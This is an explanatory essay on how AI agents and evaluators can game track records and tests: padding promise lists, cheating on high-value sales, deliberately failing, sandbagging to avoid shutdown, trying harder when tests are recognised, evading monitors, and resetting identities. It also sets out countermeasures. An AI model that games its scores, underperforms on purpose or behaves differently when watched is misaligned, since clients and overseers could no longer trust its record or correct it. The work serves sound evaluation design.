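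A promise to hold at least 0% in cash didn't count, because the rules already prevented the account from going below zero. But this definition is easy to get around. A promise to hold at least 1% in cash would have counted, and so would a promise to hold at least 20%, even though the platform already blocked trades that would leave less than 20%.

The models kept 94.36% of the promises that could be checked. They did much worse in rounds where they proposed trades. The split between trades that went through and trades that the platform blocked follows from the paper's counts:

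| Round | Promises kept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No trades proposed | 2,716 of 2,784 | 97.56% |
| Trades proposed | 176 of 281 | 62.63% |
| – and went through | 139 of 150 | 92.7% |
| – and blocked by the platform | 37 of 131 | 28.2% |
| All rounds | 2,892 of 3,065 | 94.36% |

This resembles the effect of padding. About 91% of the promises came from rounds in which the model proposed no trades and could usually keep its promise by leaving the account alone. Five random checks on the full list would miss every broken promise about 75% of the time, compared with 9% if the checks were limited to promises from rounds with proposed trades.

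The 62.63% figure overstates how often the models failed to trade as promised. When a proposal broke its risk limits, the platform blocked the entire proposal and left the account unchanged, so a promise about the account after the trade could easily fail. When trades went through, the models kept nearly 93% of their promises. In a smaller trial with US shares and funds, where blocked trades did not affect the scorable promises, models kept 25 of 31 promises in rounds where they proposed trades and all 171 in rounds where they did not.

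The share of valid rounds in which a model promised anything ranged from 0.28% for GLM-5.3 to 100% for GPT-5.4. GLM-5.3 kept all four of its promises. GPT-5.4 kept 1,005 of 1,007, which is much stronger evidence of reliability. Grok 4.20 made promises in 17% of its rounds and kept 63% of those promises.

FIDES-Live does not test whether agents pad deliberately. The paper describes no reward for making promises, and the prompt included an instruction not to add any just to fill the format. None of the models made a promise that the rule against trivial ones would have excluded. The data are also observational. Different models made the promises under different market conditions, so the table can't show that trading caused more promises to fail. All the researchers work at one company, DGrid AI.

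### Records built on cheap sales

Sellers in online marketplaces can build a misleading record in a similar way, by delivering cheap goods honestly and then cheating on expensive ones. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, called this strategy value imbalance and tested it in simulated markets. Each market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used the strategy under test. The table shows the average profit of each kind of cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's profit, under five reputation systems.

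| Reputation system | Cheats at random | Honest on cheap sales, cheats on expensive ones |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% |
| Beta Reputation System | 63% | 126% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% |

Cheating at random was less profitable than honesty in four of the five systems, but cheating only on expensive sales was more profitable in every system except Basic Trunits, an earlier design by Kerr and Cohen. In that system, a seller needs trust units in proportion to the value of each sale and loses them if it cheats. Cheap sales therefore earn too few units to support many expensive frauds.

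This supports weighting by stakes, but Basic Trunits was vulnerable to other strategies. New sellers got some free units, so cheats who kept switching to new accounts made almost three times as much as honest sellers. Sellers who offered the same goods through many accounts also did very well, which suggests a cap on promises will work only if the evaluator can stop an agent from opening more accounts.

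The simulation gave cheats some advantages. They made up two thirds of the sellers and received the full price without sending any goods. But Kerr and Cohen did not try to find the most profitable version of the strategy, and they assumed buyers always reported honestly.

*Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) describes another system that responds more strongly to cheating on large sales. In its example, a seller completes five sales worth 700 each and then cheats on one worth 2,000. The seller's score is 83% if every sale counts equally and 64% if sales are weighted by value.

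In a more recent study, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play ten sellers and ten buyers. They told the sellers to maximise their profit but did not tell them to exploit the reputation system. When questioned about their plans before acting, the sellers showed an intention to exploit value imbalance in 23.2% of cases (standard deviation 7.6 points across five runs). All of them planned to take advantage of the end of the game, when a bad reputation would no longer matter.

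These figures measure stated plans, and sellers in this market had little reason to carry out this one. Buyers could afford everything on sale, so a seller with a poor reputation still sold all its goods. There were also only two prices, $3 and $8. The 23.2% shows that the model sometimes considers the strategy, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would use it when a good record brings in more work.

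Lei and colleagues also let sellers back a claim with a deposit. A buyer that successfully challenged the claim received the deposit, less a $1 fee. The deposit for a high-quality product was $8, more than the $6 profit from selling a poor product as a good one. Sales of misdescribed products fell from about 46 to 14 per run, although total sales rose. Honest sales of cheap products can't dilute this protection, because the buyer decides whether to challenge each claim of high quality. However, the protection works only if the buyer can tell that the claim was false.

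### Would agents pad without being told to?

None of these studies lets an agent write its own list of task commitments and choose how many easy ones to add. An experiment could give each agent a pool of 20 hard tasks and 180 trivial ones, and ask which it would commit to. Hard commitments would earn a credit, while trivial ones would earn nothing and cost a few cents to complete. An agent would then have little reason to list trivial tasks unless they helped it avoid a penalty or improved its record.

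Researchers would randomly assign copies of the agent to four sets of rules. The evaluator would check either five commitments or a quarter of the list, and would publish either the unweighted share of commitments kept or a share weighted by difficulty. If agents pad their lists to avoid checks, they should list more trivial tasks when the number of checks is fixed. If they pad to improve their record, they should list more when the published share is unweighted. Any agents that list everything out of thoroughness should do so about equally under all four sets of rules.

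*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between language-model merchants that lost sales when they made false claims and merchants that did not. Those that stood to lose sales made far fewer false claims, but only after the system reminded them to think about why their ratings had fallen. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not lead them to correct themselves in the same way. A padding experiment should therefore run for several rounds and show agents their results, because a single round could miss a strategy that they learn from experience.

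The instructions should explain the rules without mentioning padding or telling the agent to maximise its earnings. Researchers could ask a separate group of copies of the agent to look for weaknesses in the rules. If those copies suggested padding and the ordinary ones didn't use it, the model would be able to find the strategy but not apply it by default.

If 20% of lists contained padding under one set of rules and 30% under another, detecting the difference would take about 290 independent lists per group. Collecting the lists would take little effort, since most of the work lies in doing the tasks. The researchers would still need to run the hard tasks, because a padded list misleads clients only if the agent breaks some of its other promises.

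## What an agent can still do when tasks are drawn for it

When tasks are drawn by lottery, an agent can't pad its list with easy tasks or avoid hard ones, but it still controls how much effort it puts into the tasks it gets. Its developer may also influence what goes into the pool, or give an agent with a bad record a new name. The evaluator can also cheat by repeating the draw until it gets a result it likes.

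### Failing on purpose

Deliberate failure can help even an agent that wants a high score, if each result affects which task comes next. A job candidate may pretend to know nothing about a topic to avoid harder questions about it. Deb and Stewart (2018), in *Optimal adaptive testing*, modelled a tester who assigns a fixed number of tasks, choosing each one in light of the earlier results, and then passes or fails the agent. The agent knows its own ability and wants to pass. If its best chance on a task is θ, it succeeds with probability

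a × θ

where a is its effort, between 0 and 1. Effort costs nothing, but the tester can't see it.

In one of their examples, the tester has three rounds and two kinds of task. She wants to pass the first two types of agent below and fail the third.

| Type of agent | Success on the first kind of task | Success on the second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100% | 20% |
| Adequate | 20% | 15% |
| Weak | 10% | 1% |

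The best test for agents that always try starts with the first kind of task. If the agent succeeds, the tester assigns that kind again. If it fails, she switches to the second kind, and one success in the remaining two rounds is enough to pass. An adequate agent has a 16% chance of passing after succeeding on the first task and a 28% chance after failing it, so it fails the first task on purpose. This helps the tester, who wants to pass that agent, but in other examples strategic failure hurts her.

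Deb and Stewart proved that agents have no reason to fail on purpose if two conditions hold. First, every agent that should pass is at least as good at every task as every agent that should fail. Second, one task is more informative than the rest, which roughly means that results on any other task resemble a noisier version of the results on that task. The tester should then assign that task in every round and pass agents with enough successes. If the first condition doesn't hold, always assigning the most informative task can be a mistake.

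Agents A and B from the earlier example violate the first condition. Suppose a client wants to hire B and avoid A. B fails 20% of easy tasks and A fails 5%, so a failure on an easy task is four times as likely to come from B as from A. A client who relied on these rates would count that failure in the agent's favour, and A could then improve its chances of being hired by deliberately failing easy tasks.

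A lottery scored by the plain success rate avoids both problems, because earlier results don't affect the draw and a failure never raises the score. But the evaluator loses the chance to shorten the test, as an adaptive test can, and any information in the pattern of failures.

This protection assumes that the agent wants a high score. An agent that earns a bonus for improving on its previous score has a reason to do badly at first. An agent may also try to hide an ability that would lead to restrictions. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models can underperform when a prompt leads them to expect bad consequences from high scores, such as a shutdown. In the paper's own experiments, underperforming was harder for models on coding tasks, where they stated an intention to do so but still wrote correct programs. OpenAI's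 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection in adversarial tests, where the researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. These tests don't measure how often it would do so in ordinary use.

Neuropsychologists look for deliberate failure by checking whether someone does worse than chance. A person who guesses on 100 questions with two options gets 40 or fewer right only about 3% of the time, so a score of 30 suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models and found that, when told to underperform, they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The check is also hard to apply to most agent tasks, such as settling a refund request, because guessing would rarely succeed and so a score can't fall much below chance.

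A more practical remedy is to ensure that low scores reduce the agent's reward, for example by rewarding each success and never rewarding improvement over its past results. However, a larger reward for high scores also makes other kinds of gaming more attractive.

Under self-selection, an agent can usually decline a task it wants to avoid, so it has less reason to fail on purpose. Random enforcement penalizes failure on a task the agent promised to do. Forced draws bring back the incentive to fail on purpose unless the evaluator counts those tasks at full weight. Letting the agent choose among several tests wouldn't help under Deb and Stewart's two conditions, but it can help when no single task is the most informative.

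### Trying harder on scored tasks

An agent's score on tasks drawn by lottery predicts its ordinary work only if it makes the same effort on both sets of tasks. If A recognises the drawn tasks as tests and spends extra computing power on them, it could score 77% while its reliability for clients stays at 69%.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

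These figures measure what models can tell when someone asks them directly, not whether a model would raise the question unprompted or behave differently as a result. The records also differed in other ways, since the tests were mostly chat-style and leaned towards short questions, while much of the real agent work was coding sessions. In a separate experiment with six models, Li and colleagues found that which model produced a real conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed.

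There is less evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that signals inside Claude Mythos Preview suggested it suspected a test in about 29% of records from the main set of behavioural tests. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports hints of test recognition and reasoning about grading, with "only modest behavioral effects". thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog post about an earlier model, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing these signals modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour and had limited effects elsewhere. These findings concern safety more than effort, so they provide little evidence on whether agents work harder on scored refund requests.

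People behave differently once a trial period ends. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) cites Ichino and Riphahn (2005), who found that Italian bank employees were absent more often once they had protection from dismissal.

Cetemen and Dilmé's own model shows why a harder test may not solve the problem. An employer can hire an agent, fire it or keep it on probation at a cost. A weak agent can imitate a good one during probation, also at a cost. If the test makes imitation worthwhile, weak and good agents look the same and the employer learns nothing. For a test that can only lead to a pass, the employer therefore has to keep

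pass rate × gain from passing ≤ cost of imitation

Suppose a weak agent gains $100 by passing now instead of staying on probation, and imitating a diligent agent costs it $5 a day. If a diligent agent had a 10% chance of passing each day, imitation would be worth $10 a day and the weak agent would do it. To avoid hiring the weak agent, the employer has to keep the chance at 5% or below, so a good agent waits at least 20 days on average.

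Evaluators may also test less once they feel confident. In the model, an employer who can't commit to future tests gradually weakens them during much of the probation, while one who can commit keeps their strength constant, even when almost certain about the agent.

The best countermeasure is to draw the scored tasks from ordinary work after the agent has finished it. The agent then can't tell which tasks will count, so it has no reason to treat them differently. But ordinary requests don't come with an answer key, so someone has to judge each result. Hiding the draw also doesn't ensure that the agent tries hard, only that it tries equally hard on every task. As with random enforcement, trying hard is worthwhile only if the reward multiplied by the chance of a check outweighs the effort.

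An evaluator who prefers separate tests can compare their results with those from a sample of live work. Detecting a gap between 77% and 69% would take about 480 test tasks and 480 live ones, by the same standard used earlier to compare A and B.

Self-selection avoids this problem if the record includes every paid job, but an agent may still try harder for clients who leave ratings. Random enforcement also avoids it if the evaluator makes the draw after the deadline. Forced draws are more vulnerable to it because an agent may guess which tasks were forced.

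### Who controls the pool

A fair draw gives an unbiased score for whatever is in the pool. On the original pool of 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, B leads A by 76% to 69%. If someone removes 18 of the hard tasks, perhaps because the instructions seem unclear, A leads by 77.6% to 77.3%, even though the draw is still fair.

Developers write many of the tests for their own models, and often have good reasons to change them. OpenAI built one set of safety tests around conversations that its existing models didn't handle well, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It dropped two older tests because recent models scored near the maximum, leaving little room to measure improvement.

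Choosing tasks because an older model failed them can exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail 20 of 100 tasks, including 10 that both fail. On the old model's 20 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 50%, although they are equally reliable over all 100 tasks. Similarly, OpenAI expected two older models to score lower on its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, because the test set consisted of attacks designed to work on earlier models.

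A developer can also train an agent on the pool from which tasks are drawn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the only ARC-AGI-1 tasks the company had trained on were the public training tasks. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. A correction states that the training data also included the public test tasks. Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on those tasks with the ARC Foundation's reported results on a semi-private set, which Anthropic had not trained on.

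That correction was possible because an outside organisation had kept some tasks back. An evaluator can do the same and announce the rules for adding and removing tasks before seeing any results. When the pool changes, the evaluator can run the same agents on both versions to show how much the change affects their scores. These measures cost money, and outsiders can't check hidden tasks for mistakes. Clients can avoid some of these problems by drawing tasks from their own past requests, if they have enough of them.

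Every design is vulnerable to changes in the task pool. Coverage under self-selection depends on which tasks count as part of the pool, and forced draws can't include a task that someone has removed. Random enforcement gives the agent even more control, because the agent writes the list of commitments and can pad it with easy ones.

### Starting again under a new name

A score can influence future behaviour only if it stays attached to the agent. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can abandon its identity. A better and longer record brings the agent more business. In each period, it can either work honestly for a fee or steal part of the money clients have entrusted to it and start again with a poor record.

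A good reputation gives the agent more future income to lose, but also more to steal. If reputation changes very slowly and the agent has no deposit, the temptation to steal grows with reputation when

θ × (1 − β) > f

θ is the share of the money the agent can steal, f is its fee as a share of that money, and β is the value today of a dollar earned one period later. In the paper's basic numerical example, θ is 0.7 and f is 0.06. With β = 0.9, the left side is 0.07, so a better reputation makes stealing more attractive. With β = 0.95, the left side falls to 0.035, and a better reputation makes the agent more likely to stay honest.

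The inequality shows only the direction of the effect. To see when stealing pays, suppose β is 0.9, a restart costs $50 and the new identity handles $10 per period. A deposit costs the agent 3% of the amount deposited each period because it can't use that money elsewhere.

| Money handled per period | Deposit | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | None | $240 | $235 |
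| $1,000 | None | $600 | $655 |
| $1,000 | 10% | $570 | $555 |

Without a deposit, stealing is profitable once the agent handles more than about $446 per period, so the agent with the better reputation is the one that cheats. A 10% deposit reverses this. These values come from a simple formula that treats the agent's record as nearly constant while it works honestly. The formula became less accurate when Gatta and colleagues solved the model with a record that changes faster.

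In the model, a larger deposit leads honest agents to put less effort into quality, because it makes extra business less profitable. A platform can also erase the whole record of an agent it catches cheating. Gatta and colleagues found that this generally discouraged cheating more than lowering the agent's score but leaving the length of its record intact.

An operator can also exploit luck by entering the same agent under several identities at once. If A takes a lottery test of 100 tasks under ten names, its best score will be about 76% on average, which matches B's true reliability. The platform can prevent this by tying every record to a verified company and publishing all of that company's results. But verification makes entry harder for honest newcomers, and the platform still has to decide when a new version of an agent should get a new record.

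Being able to create a new identity easily helps an agent most under self-selection, because it can quickly rebuild its record with easy jobs. Random assignment slows this down by giving it hard tasks too. Under random enforcement, the deposit already provides some protection, but only if it exceeds what the agent can gain by leaving. Mandatory random assignment makes the rebuilt record more accurate, but it doesn't make starting over more expensive.

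### A draw that nobody can repeat

An evaluator can exploit luck just as an operator with ten accounts can. If it draws ten separate sets of 100 tasks and publishes A's best result, the reported score will again average about 76%. It could also publish the worst result to favour a competitor. Each set is a random sample, so inspecting the published tasks wouldn't reveal the selection.

To prevent this, the evaluator should seal the pool before the draw by publishing a cryptographic hash of it. It should also announce the number of tasks, the scoring rule and a future public source of random numbers, such as a particular national lottery drawing. Anyone can later check that those numbers select the tasks it used. If the evaluator seals each task separately, it can reveal only the ones drawn, but it will have to replace the revealed tasks if agents could train on them.

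The evaluator and the developer can also produce the random number together. Each seals a secret number, then they reveal both numbers and combine them to select the tasks. Neither can control the result alone. But whoever reveals second can see the outcome first and refuse to continue, so the rules need a penalty for refusing.

Even after a fair draw, the evaluator can repeat the test, sometimes for good reason. In its corrections to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports finding more unintended solutions to BrowseComp questions. In one set-up, it marked three of them as wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In another, it blocked the leaked answers and reran 11 questions. The system still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Both methods are reasonable, but an evaluator that chooses between them after seeing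 the results can pick the one that gives the higher score. It should set the rule in advance and publish the original results as well.

Developers can also test their agents in private and submit only a version that does well. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) models a similar problem, in which someone can run a test before it is required and conceal an unfavourable result. They can benefit from doing this when testing is cheap enough. If every official test were entered in a public register before it began, a developer couldn't hide a failed official attempt. The register wouldn't reveal private practice, so the evaluator would still need tasks that the developer has never seen.

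A purely self-selected record needs no draw, but both hybrids do. Under random enforcement, an evaluator that could repeat the draw might do so until it found broken promises, to collect more penalties. With forced draws, it could choose the declined tasks it expected the agent to fail. The same public procedure works for both hybrids, provided the agent seals its commitments or refusals before the random numbers appear.
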